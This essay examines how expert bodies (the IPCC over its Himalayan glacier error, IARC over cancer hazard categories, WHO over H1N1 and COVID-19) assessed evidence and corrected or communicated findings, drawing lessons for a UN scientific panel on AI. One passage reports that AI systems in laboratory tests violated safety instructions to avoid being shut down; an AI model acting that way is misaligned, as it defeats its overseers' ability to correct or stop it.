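Grading evidence is only useful if the assessors know where it came from, and in the best-known mistake in an IPCC report, they apparently did not. A paragraph in the 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change warned that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Hundreds of millions of people depend on rivers that these glaciers help to feed. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, calculated that the glaciers would have to melt 25 times faster between 1999 and 2035 than they had between 1960 and 1999.

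### Where the date came from

One sentence in the IPCC paragraph predicted that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, but the next predicted that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by that year, which would leave a fifth of their area. The glaciers actually cover about 33,000 square kilometres.

The second sentence goes back to a 1996 UNESCO document by the glacier specialist V. M. Kotlyakov. Kotlyakov was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350, and someone probably swapped the digits.

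The usual account traces the first sentence to an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, whom *New Scientist* quoted in 1999 as predicting that most glaciers in the region would vanish within 40 years. The campaign group WWF repeated the claim in a 2005 report, which the IPCC cited. Hasnain's study contained no such date, and he later denied having given one. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035*, he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier but did not ask for a correction because it had not appeared in a scientific journal.

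*Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) showed that this account is incomplete. Both sentences match, almost word for word, an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*, which already had 2035 in place of Kotlyakov's 2350. The best clue to the IPCC's source is an arithmetic error. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but the magazine divided by 21 instead of 121 and got 135. The IPCC's table also has 135, while WWF's has the correct 23.

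Banerjee and Collins suspect that an IPCC author pasted the magazine's text into some notes and lost the source, and that a colleague later added the WWF reference because the subject looked similar. They call this speculation, but it fits the timing, since the reference appeared only in the final draft, after a reviewer had complained that the section cited almost nothing. If the section had cited the magazine, a reviewer would probably have objected.

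### What the reviewers noticed

The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments, so outsiders could reconstruct how the mistake got through. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found that six experts had reviewed the first draft of the section without criticising it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University spotted a contradiction and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The IPCC authors left the text unchanged and noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed out that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing, and suggested papers to read. The authors replied that they could not get hold of them.

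Japan's government questioned how probable the melting was. The authors added the word "likely" to the second sentence and did not change the first. Banerjee and Collins counted eight comments to which the authors replied that they had revised the text. In five of those cases, the text had not changed.

Review editors are supposed to catch evasive replies like these. The IPCC had created the role after a dispute over changes to a chapter of its 1995 report. But the glacier paragraph was a small part of a chapter on Asia that drew 1,553 comments, and the editors let the replies pass.

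Two other checks nearly worked. India's government called the claim "very drastic" when it appeared in the draft summary for policymakers, and asked for it to be referenced or deleted. The authors removed the passage while shortening the summary, but left the claim in the chapter. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author of the volume on physical science, says he warned the IPCC in 2006, before publication. The Asia chapter could also have drawn on the detailed section on glaciers in that volume.

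### How the IPCC's leaders answered

Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, found Kotlyakov's document and worked out what had probably happened. Bagla (2009) reported the finding for the BBC on 5 December in *Himalayan glaciers melting deadline 'a mistake'*. One of the chapter's lead authors denied that the facts were wrong. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, said he had nothing to add on glaciers.

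Pachauri used the phrase "voodoo science" to dismiss a recent Indian paper on the glaciers. Hot Topic's *IPCC's Pachauri fights back* explains that he was not responding to the discovery of the error, though people often quote him as if he were. The Indian paper did not mention 2035. It suggested that the glaciers might be retreating in delayed reaction to medieval warmth, and Cogley and colleagues also thought it mistaken. Pachauri's later explanation was harder to defend. He said he had not known of the error before the Copenhagen climate summit in December, but Bagla told The Times (2010) that he had asked Pachauri about it in November.

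By 19 January a vice-chairman, Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, had admitted the mistake to the BBC (Black, 2010). The official statement came the next day, more than six weeks after Bagla's article. The IPCC's leadership expressed regret for the "poor application" of its procedures and referred to "poorly substantiated estimates" (IPCC, 2010). They did not say clearly that the date was wrong or that they would correct it.

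The InterAcademy Council found ordinary reasons for the delay. The IPCC's senior communications post was vacant, and the teams behind the 2007 report had disbanded. The plenary usually met once a year, and nobody had clear authority to act between meetings. The slow response probably did more harm than the original carelessness, because a plain correction in December would have given journalists much less to write about.

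### The InterAcademy Council review

Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked for an outside review in a letter of 10 March 2010, according to the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the review committee. Its members included Mario Molina, who had helped discover the danger of CFCs. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, paid for the review.

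The committee examined the IPCC's procedures and did not reassess climate science. It held public sessions, conducted interviews and sent out a questionnaire. More than 400 people contributed, including critics of the IPCC. Twelve outside experts reviewed the draft, and the committee finished in August.

It judged the IPCC successful overall but thought its management had not kept up with the work. Between the first and fourth assessments, the number of authors had tripled and the reports had become four times as long. The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations over the next three years, as its chronology for a later review of its rules shows (IPCC (2026)), but it rejected or weakened others:

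| Subject | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Management | An executive committee to act between plenaries, with three independent members, and an elected executive director | Committee created in May 2011 without the independent members; no executive director |
| Review editors | Summarise the most serious objections, so that authors concentrate on those | Procedures revised in November 2011, but authors still answer every comment |
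| Uncertainty | Describe the evidence in the same way in every volume, and give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes | Common guidance for the next assessment |
| Grey literature | Define unacceptable sources, and mark unreviewed ones in the report | Blogs and most newspapers excluded; later reports do not mark unreviewed sources |
| Conflict of interest | A strict policy covering leaders, authors, review editors and staff | Policy, with a disclosure form, in 2011 |
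| Communication | Quick replies to criticism, and rules on who speaks for the IPCC | Strategy adopted in June 2012 |

The committee's advice on uncertainty addressed a problem that extended beyond the glacier paragraph. The impacts volume had stated with "high confidence" that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by "up to 50%" by 2020. This claim was based on a few unpublished studies, and the words "up to" made it almost impossible to disprove, since a fall of 1 per cent would fit it. The committee wanted authors to state how much evidence they had and how far experts agreed, which is similar in spirit to WHO's GRADE ratings.

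Critics had questioned Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies, but the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy against which to judge it. The committee did not investigate the allegations. It wanted future chairs to serve for only one assessment, because the existing two-term limit allowed a chair to serve for about 12 years. Pachauri, then in his second term, stayed until 2015.

Some of these problems have outlasted the reforms. The committee had warned that the review would not be truly independent while the leaders of each working group chose the review editors. In early 2026 members of the IPCC's bureau were still discussing review editors who came from the same institutions as the authors. Some called the handling of conflicts of interest opaque and complained that working groups treated similar cases differently.

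### The rate of errors and the effect on trust

The Dutch government ordered a separate check after another mistake turned up in the same volume, which gave the share of the Netherlands below sea level as 55 per cent instead of 26 per cent. The wrong figure had come from the country's environmental assessment agency, PBL, which also did the check.

PBL traced 32 summary conclusions about regional impacts back to the chapters. In July 2010 it reported that none contained a significant error, although the reasoning behind some was hard to follow and the summary concentrated on harmful effects. This is reassuring about the part of the report that ministers read, but it is weaker evidence about the full 938-page volume, because the glacier claim was not in the summary for policymakers.

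Nobody seems to have measured an error rate for the whole assessment. Jeffrey Kargel, who had helped to expose the mistake, called it a "paragraph comedy of errors" in an otherwise very accurate document (Kargel 2010, *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly*). Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate* (2011) reported that people had searched the report rigorously and found no other substantial error. Whether that is right depends on what counts as substantial. The African yield claim was not false in the way the 2035 date was, but the authors' confidence in it was unjustified.

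The effect on public trust is harder to judge. The InterAcademy Council cited British and American polls showing a fall in confidence in climate science. In one BBC poll, the share of British adults who thought climate change was happening fell from 83 per cent in November 2009 to 75 per cent in February 2010. But the same months included the theft of climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia, the disappointing Copenhagen summit and an unusually cold winter. In the United States, surveys by Jon Krosnick of Stanford University found that trust in environmental scientists barely changed, at 68 per cent in 2008 and 71 per cent in 2010. The affair clearly hurt the IPCC's standing with journalists and some governments for a while, but the evidence that it changed what the public believed is weak.

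### Would stricter rules on sources have helped?

Cogley and colleagues argued that the IPCC's authors could have avoided the errors by concentrating on peer-reviewed work. They were partly right, since no journal article supported 2035. But the correct date, 2350, was also in an unreviewed document, and anyone who had opened it would have seen the mistake. The IPCC's rules already told authors to check the quality of such sources, label them in the reference list and give copies to the working group's leaders. The glacier paragraph did not follow these rules, and a stricter rule would also have needed enforcing.

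The committee therefore rejected a ban on grey literature. A ban would also have affected some subjects much more than others. In the 2001 assessment, journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references on physical science, but only 59 per cent of those on impacts and 36 per cent of those on cutting emissions. Much of the useful information on farming, energy and local adaptation comes from government agencies, companies and international organisations.

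An AI panel that accepted only journal articles would lose even more, because much of its evidence is in preprints and company reports. Publication in a journal doesn't guarantee that a source is good either. Monsanto, for example, helped write a journal review of glyphosate.

The most useful safeguard would be to have someone other than the passage's author trace each important figure back to whoever measured it. This works as well for a blog post as for a journal article, and it would have caught the glacier error in an afternoon. It would not catch a company that measured honestly but reported only its best results, because the check would end with the company's own figures. The panel could at least state next to each such figure whether anyone outside the company had reproduced it. A strict rule on sources might still protect a panel's reputation, since critics find it easier to mock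 a citation to a campaign group or a company blog, but it would do so partly by excluding evidence that readers need.

### Correcting reports on AI

The IPCC adopted a written protocol for errors in 2011 and added deadlines in 2013. The protocol covers mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It excludes new evidence and differences of opinion, so that critics cannot use it to reopen every argument. For AI, such a protocol would leave out the most common problem, which is that findings go out of date. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down was fair in July 2025, but within months it was a poor guide to newer tools. An AI panel would need a way to mark findings as out of date as well as wrong.

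The UN AI Panel, which writes its own rules, does not appear to have published an equivalent protocol. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and money and might have tried to shape the advice. This protects the Panel from interference, but it seems to leave nobody outside the Panel who could insist on a correction.

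The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called its first report preliminary, which gives it an opportunity to correct any mistakes when it publishes the comprehensive report in 2027. More reports should follow every year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have gone further by having working groups publish their reports as drafts and make them final only after consulting a separate committee of experts. Outsiders could then find errors before the final version, whereas the IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until the report is finished.

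The glacier claim had been in print for more than two and a half years when Bagla's article appeared, and by then the people responsible for it had dispersed. The terms of all 40 members of the UN AI Panel end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. If an error in the 2027 report took as long to find, the members who wrote the report would already have left the panel, unless the UN had reappointed them.

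## Hazard categories and how the public reads them: IARC

The IPCC's glacier date was wrong, but even a correct assessment can leave many people believing something false. This has happened several times to IARC, WHO's cancer agency, mostly because people confuse a hazard with a risk.

IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. Strong sunlight is a cancer hazard everywhere, but the risk is much higher for a roofer in Queensland than for an office worker in Norway. IARC's *Monographs* assess only hazards, although the title of the series confusingly referred to carcinogenic "risks" until 2019.

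### How a working group classifies an agent

IARC announces the agents it will review about a year ahead and recruits a separate working group for each volume. The group meets in Lyon for about eight days. Members may not have a conflict of interest, but IARC can invite a few specialists who do if their knowledge is essential. These specialists join the discussions but cannot write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. IARC's conflict-of-interest rules fall between those of the ozone technology panel and those of the tobacco treaty.

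The group grades three kinds of evidence. Evidence from people is "sufficient" if the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, and "limited" if a causal link is credible but one of those explanations remains possible. Confounding means that something else explains the link, for example if people who eat a lot of bacon also smoke more. Sufficient evidence from animals usually requires tumours in two species or in two independent studies. Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent might cause cancer, such as by damaging DNA, and it counts most when it comes from exposed people.

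The group then combines the grades:

| Group | Meaning | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of these, including one from people or human cells: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence |
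| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else |

IARC's groups rank how certain experts are that an agent can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. A thoroughly studied weak carcinogen can therefore be in Group 1 while a barely studied potent one is in Group 3. IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance. Group 3 often reflects a lack of research, so it does not mean that an agent is safe.

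### Processed meat in 2015

In October 2015, 22 experts from 10 countries evaluated meat, according to UICC's *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015). They put processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages, in Group 1 because there was convincing evidence that it causes bowel cancer. They put red meat in Group 2A, based on limited evidence in people and strong mechanistic evidence. Group 1 also contains tobacco smoke, asbestos and plutonium.

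IARC estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day, roughly one hot dog sausage, raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18 per cent. This is a relative increase, so its importance depends on how common the disease already is. Suppose that 60 in every 1,000 people who eat no processed meat get bowel cancer at some point in their lives, which is close to the overall British rate. If all 1,000 ate 50 grams a day, about 71 would get it, an increase of 11.

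In a video interview, IARC's Kurt Straif called this a small risk and compared it to the risk of lung cancer from passive smoking (IARC (2015)). The two relative increases are similar, but lung cancer is much rarer among people who have never smoked. The table assumes that about 10 in 1,000 of them get it:

| Exposure (all in Group 1) | Cancer | Lifetime cases per 1,000 people without it | With it |
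|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g of processed meat a day | Bowel | 60 | 71 |
| Second-hand smoke | Lung | 10 | 12 |
| Long-term smoking | Lung | 10 | 150 to 300 |

Straif added that processed meat still matters for public health because so many people eat it. The Global Burden of Disease project estimated at the time that diets high in processed meat caused about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million for tobacco.

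Barnes (2015) complained that headlines such as "processed meats rank alongside smoking as cancer causes – WHO" misrepresented IARC. That headline was accurate about the hazard category, but most readers would take it as a claim about how dangerous processed meat is. Within days, WHO had to explain that nobody was telling people to give up processed meat altogether.

IARC was partly to blame. Its announcement included Straif's statement that an individual's risk "remains small", which Country Guide quoted in *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can*. But the announcement gave the 18 per cent figure without a baseline, so readers could not tell whether it meant 11 extra cases in 1,000 or only one.

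Nearly eleven years after IARC classified red and processed meat, WHO still has not recommended how much to eat, though it has advised moderation since 2002. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that the data available in 2015 did not show whether any amount is safe, and that WHO is developing a guideline on this.

### Aspartame in 2023

WHO tried to avoid a repeat with aspartame, a sweetener used in many diet drinks. On 14 July 2023 IARC published its hazard classification together with a risk assessment by JECFA, the joint food additives committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

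IARC put aspartame in Group 2B, citing limited evidence that it causes a type of liver cancer. JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is 2,800 milligrams for an adult weighing 70 kilograms. According to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams, so this adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit.

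The example with cans gave people something they could compare with their own habits, which the processed meat announcement had not done. But Reuters had reported two weeks earlier that IARC was about to call aspartame a possible carcinogen, so many people heard about the hazard before the dose. The headline of Nutrition Insight's *Sweet relief?* described consumers as "left confused" even after the joint release.

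The two bodies' questions also partly overlapped, since both assessed the evidence linking aspartame to cancer in people. JECFA judged it "not convincing", while IARC called it "limited". These judgments are compatible, because IARC uses "limited" for evidence that is credible but falls short of convincing. A reader who saw only those terms could reasonably have thought that the two WHO bodies disagreed.

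### What readers make of the categories

Researchers have studied how the public understands IARC's categories most closely for mobile phones. In May 2011 IARC put the radio waves that phones emit in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". In an online survey about the announcement, most participants misunderstood "possibly carcinogenic" and IARC's description of how much the risk might increase. They also greatly overestimated the possible danger.

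Freudenstein and colleagues tested whether clearer wording would help. They gave people short texts about mobile phones, framed as either hazard identification or risk assessment. Most people thought they were reading a risk assessment, whichever version they were given, according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for EFSA. One possible reason is that the hazard version often contained the word "risk". Another is that people who read that something may cause cancer tend to assume it is dangerous at any exposure.

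Professionals can also confuse hazard with risk. In the same report, fewer than a third of food industry workers on a training course could correctly define the two terms at the start. They did better afterwards, but a public body cannot train everyone who reads about its findings in a newspaper.

Journalists also decide which other members of a category to mention. The statistics website Understanding Uncertainty noted that newspapers covering the 2011 decision could make phones sound alarming by listing them with DDT and exhaust fumes, or harmless by listing them with coffee. Both comparisons were correct, since all of these were then in Group 2B.

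### Outdated classes or a necessary first step?

Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016) argue in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* that assessors should stop classifying chemicals by hazard alone. They say IARC's scheme reflects a 1970s belief that chemicals divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens, so that society could ban the first kind and use the second. But about half of all chemicals tested, including natural ones, cause tumours in rodents at very high doses, and agents in the same class can differ in potency by a factor of up to ten million. IARC puts processed meat in the same class as mustard gas, and Boobis and colleagues use this example to argue that people cannot judge from the class alone how strictly to avoid an agent.

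They are most concerned that regulators and companies sometimes act on the classification alone, when it was supposed to prompt a fuller assessment, and abandon useful products for substitutes that may be less well tested. In California, for example, an IARC classification can put a substance on the state's list of chemicals that require a warning, although a company can avoid the warning by showing that exposure is low enough.

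Some of the critics had a stake in the argument. One worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta, and Boobis and Angelo Moretto had led the JMPR meeting that disagreed with IARC on glyphosate that year. The critics also overstate when they write that the warning flags are never removed. Such moves are rare, but IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 in 1999 and did the same with coffee in 2016.

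IARC's defenders reply that scientists must establish that an agent can cause cancer before they can calculate how often it does. IARC adds that it identifies hazards even where the risk looks low because many populations' exposure is unknown. Its scheme also distinguishes between agents more than the critics suggest. Tumours in animals alone normally justify only Group 2B, and by 2014 about half of the more than 900 agents that IARC had evaluated were in Group 3.

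The Food Packaging Forum reports a more political argument from the campaign group ChemSec, that companies can delay a risk assessment by asking for more data and that its result depends on which data they supply. This concern is realistic, since pesticide companies have failed to give the EU some of their brain studies.

Boobis and colleagues later conceded that hazard identification may have some value for poorly tested chemicals and for lifestyle factors such as diet, but they still opposed it for well-studied substances that need a regulator's approval. The Food Packaging Forum pointed out that they did not say who should decide when a substance is well studied. In *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2022), the same group proposed sorting substances by potency and by how they cause cancer.

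The defenders are right that hazard identification is a necessary first step, but IARC could publish a risk estimate with it. That would answer much of the critics' best evidence, which concerns how people use the categories. For many agents, though, nobody has the exposure data needed to estimate the risk. IARC could then either stay silent about a real hazard or announce it and say that the size of the risk is unknown, and the second seems better.

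### "Catastrophic harm" in the headlines

Something similar happened when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In the press release, the UN quoted the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. That sentence is not in the report, where the panel made the narrower statement that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. The panel wrote separately that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

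Reuters opened its story with the lack of a guarantee and attributed it to the whole Panel. The Express Tribune in Pakistan ran the story as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The Jerusalem Post gave it an accurate headline about AI outpacing science and policy, but a garbled browser-tab title, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, called the lack of a guarantee the assessment's "startling conclusion". *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, was much calmer and quoted Bengio further down. The UN was partly responsible for the alarming coverage, since UN News (2026) used the subheading "Better world or catastrophic harm?"

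These headlines turned a statement about what scientists cannot rule out into one about what AI could do. The two are logically close, but "could cause" suggests that someone has found evidence of a danger, while scientists may be unable to rule one out only because they know too little. Aviation regulators can estimate how often airliners crash, even though nobody can guarantee that one won't. There is no comparable figure for AI catastrophes.

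Some evidence supported the warning. The Panel reported that, in laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. In IARC's terms, this is evidence of a hazard, but it gives little indication of how likely a catastrophe is.

At the launch, the other co-chair, Maria Ressa, told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript. She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation among the 40 members. The sentence in the headlines was a co-chair's comment, so it did not have to go through the same process.

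Elsewhere the Panel separated hazard from risk quite well. It wrote that studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed to make and use biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

### What a category for AI capabilities would have to state

AI companies already sort their models into categories that can confuse people in much the same way as IARC's. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed that threshold. Both decisions were sensible precautions, but a reader who sees only "High" cannot tell whether a company has demonstrated a serious danger or merely failed to rule one out.

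A panel that wanted to avoid this would have to report several things separately. The example here is invented:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A beginner breaks into a small company's network |
| Certainty | Moderate: one randomised trial with 200 beginners on a replica network |
| Size of the effect | 12 in 100 succeeded with the model, and 4 in 100 with only a search engine |
| Conditions | The public version, with its usual safeguards and web access |
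| Date | October 2026; later versions not tested |

The line on size gives both success rates because "three times as likely" alone would repeat the mistake made with the 18 per cent, which was to give a relative figure by itself. The line on certainty could follow IARC in distinguishing kinds of evidence. It would give the most weight to trials with people, less to tests of the model alone, and the least to inferences from similar models.

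The scheme would also need separate labels for models that nobody has tested properly and models that have passed demanding tests. IARC puts poorly studied agents in Group 3 along with well-studied agents that show no sign of causing cancer, though a working group may add a sentence to identify the second kind.

The conditions matter more for AI than for meat. Processed meat stays the same after IARC classifies it, but a developer can give a model new tools, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. The Panel therefore wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. Even a good test would measure only what people can do with a system, while the risk also depends on how many of them will try. For the worst harms, a panel would usually have to list that number as unknown.

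## Advice in an emergency: H1N1 and COVID-19

IARC can announce its subjects a year ahead, and even the Ozone Trends Panel had 17 months. When a new disease starts to spread, WHO may have to advise governments within days, using data that will look poor a month later. Critics accused WHO of overreacting to H1N1 influenza in 2009 and of reacting too slowly to COVID-19 in 2020.

### What the Emergency Committee decides

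The International Health Regulations are a treaty that binds nearly every country. They allow WHO's Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that risks spreading disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults an Emergency Committee, which WHO assembles for each event, mostly from a standing list of experts. The committee can propose temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers, which are not binding on governments.

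The committee's role is only to advise. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine members opposed it and six supported it. The arrangement formally separates assessment from decision, as at UNSCEAR. But the committee must advise on whether to declare an emergency, and members can hardly do that without considering what a declaration would achieve.

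### The 2009 declaration

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first emergency under the Regulations on 25 April 2009, soon after laboratories identified a new H1N1 virus in Mexico and the United States. WHO ranked influenza outbreaks on a separate scale of six phases, and on 11 June Chan raised the outbreak to the sixth, a pandemic. The criteria for that phase were based on how widely a virus was spreading, not how ill it made people, and Chan said at the time that the pandemic would probably be moderate.

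Some governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine as soon as WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration committed public money before anyone knew how severe the disease was. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, put the industry's investment in the vaccine at about $4 billion. A year later governments were getting out of their contracts, and antiviral drugs worth billions lay unused in warehouses. Harvey Fineberg, who led WHO's official review, later quoted estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths, according to *Fineberg*, a report by the American news service CIDRAP. That toll is similar to that of a fairly mild flu season, although more of the dead were young.

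For years WHO had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but it removed the phrase in early May 2009, about a month before it declared H1N1 a pandemic. Critics concluded that it had changed the definition to fit a mild virus. WHO answered that the phrase came from a web page and had never been one of its formal criteria. That was true, but officials and journalists had reasonably believed the web page, and WHO changed it without explaining why.

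Gerd Gigerenzer, a German specialist in risk communication, told Cohen and Carter that WHO had no scientific basis for expecting two billion cases. He said only one or two people in 1,000 had caught the virus during the winter in Australia and New Zealand. This comparison was probably unfair, because most people with flu never take a test. Maria Van Kerkhove and colleagues later pooled blood tests from 19 countries and estimated that about 24 per cent of people had caught the virus in the first year, which would be roughly 1.6 billion worldwide. WHO was not far wrong about how widely the virus would spread, but it did a poor job of explaining that most infections would do little harm.

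### Secret names and paid experts

The Emergency Committee of 2009 had 16 members, and WHO named only the chair, saying that secrecy protected the others from outside influence. Yet WHO published the names of the members of its standing committee on vaccines, with summaries of their interests. That committee's chair, David Salisbury, told Cohen and Carter that journalists had abused his members for decisions they had no part in, because nobody knew who had given the advice.

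The two reporters identified three of the secret members. Two worked for public bodies in Japan and Britain. The third, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which made both a vaccine and an antiviral. The payment was worth disclosing, but it was small compared with what people had begun to suspect. WHO published the full list of members in August 2010, after declaring the pandemic over.

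The investigation's best evidence concerned guidance WHO published in 2004, which told countries that wanted to use antivirals in a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden wrote the annex containing this advice while Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy. He said he had filled in WHO's declaration form, and the experts who wrote two other annexes had disclosed similar ties in medical journals. WHO published none of these ties with the guidance, and Chan's office later refused to release the forms.

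Medical Xpress (2010) noted that the BMJ article gave no direct evidence that the payments had influenced WHO's advice. The withheld trial data may have mattered more, because a committee with no industry ties might well have recommended stockpiling too if it had read only the published trials. Roche said that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by 60 per cent, but Cochrane's reviewers could not verify this from what the company had released. In 2014, after obtaining the full trial reports, they found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

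### What the Fineberg review found

In June 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained that the response had wasted public money, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*. WHO rejected the charge of industry influence. It had already commissioned a review from a panel of outside experts led by Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of the panel's 29 members were on the standing list from which WHO had drawn the Emergency Committee.

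The panel's preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). Its final report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), followed in May. The panel found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. But it criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of severity, for an overcomplicated system of phases, and for keeping the committee's names secret. WHO normally withheld such names until a meeting ended, which made sense for a one-day meeting but not for a committee that advised for more than a year.

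The panel had access to WHO's files but could not compel drug companies to share theirs. Its finding is good evidence that nobody paid to have a pandemic declared, but weaker evidence against subtler influence, such as years of sponsored meetings where experts and companies came to favor the same drugs.

The review's most important conclusion, which was unrelated to the scandal, was that the world was poorly prepared for a severe influenza pandemic or any "similarly global, sustained and threatening" emergency, a warning Fineberg (2015) recalled in *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*.

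### January 2020

For COVID-19 WHO published the names of the Emergency Committee. Its members met by teleconference for less than eight hours over 22 and 23 January 2020. China had 557 confirmed cases, of whom 17 had died. (The statement from WHO (2020) gives this as 4 per cent. It is 3 per cent, the sort of slip that gets into a text written in a hurry.)

The committee's members agreed that the situation was urgent but split over whether it was an emergency, so the committee advised against declaring one yet. Several members thought it was too early to declare one because the choice was "restrictive and binary". The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert and offered to meet again in about ten days.

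WHO's Emergency Committee on COVID-19 met again after seven days, on 30 January 2020. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, and there were 83 more in 18 other countries, according to WHO (2020). Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency that day.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments did little after the declaration. Many acted only when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although the term then had no legal force under the Regulations. An earlier declaration would therefore probably have made less difference than those arguing about it suggest.

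Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them, as the United States had. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency", a level above an ordinary emergency, for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The committee had wanted a lower level of alert instead. Negotiators discussed one, called an "early action alert", but dropped it, so a committee with the evidence of 23 January 2020 would still have to answer yes or no. The amendments also require the Director-General to tell governments who sits on the committee, so WHO can't keep the members' names secret from them as it did in 2009.

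### Airborne transmission

On 28 March 2020 WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It was relying on a distinction that infection-control doctors had used for decades. They classed particles larger than 5 micrometres as droplets, which were supposed to fall to the ground within a metre or two. They reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles, which spread through smaller particles that drift. The distinction matters because keeping one's distance and washing hands should stop droplets, while drifting particles call for ventilation and tight-fitting masks called respirators.

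Aerosol scientists, who study particles in air, thought the cut-off was wrong because much larger particles can stay airborne long enough for someone across a room to inhale them. Some outbreaks were also hard to explain with droplets. After a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, 52 of the 60 people who had sung with one ill member were confirmed or probable cases.

In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an open letter, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Within days WHO conceded that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it changed a web page to include inhaling the virus among the main ways of catching it, and in December 2021 it added the word "airborne" to the page. In April 2024 WHO and four large public health agencies agreed new terms. Under these, people with a respiratory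 infection give off "infectious respiratory particles" of any size, with no dividing line at 5 micrometres, and "transmission through the air" covers both inhaling the particles and having them land on the eyes, nose or mouth.

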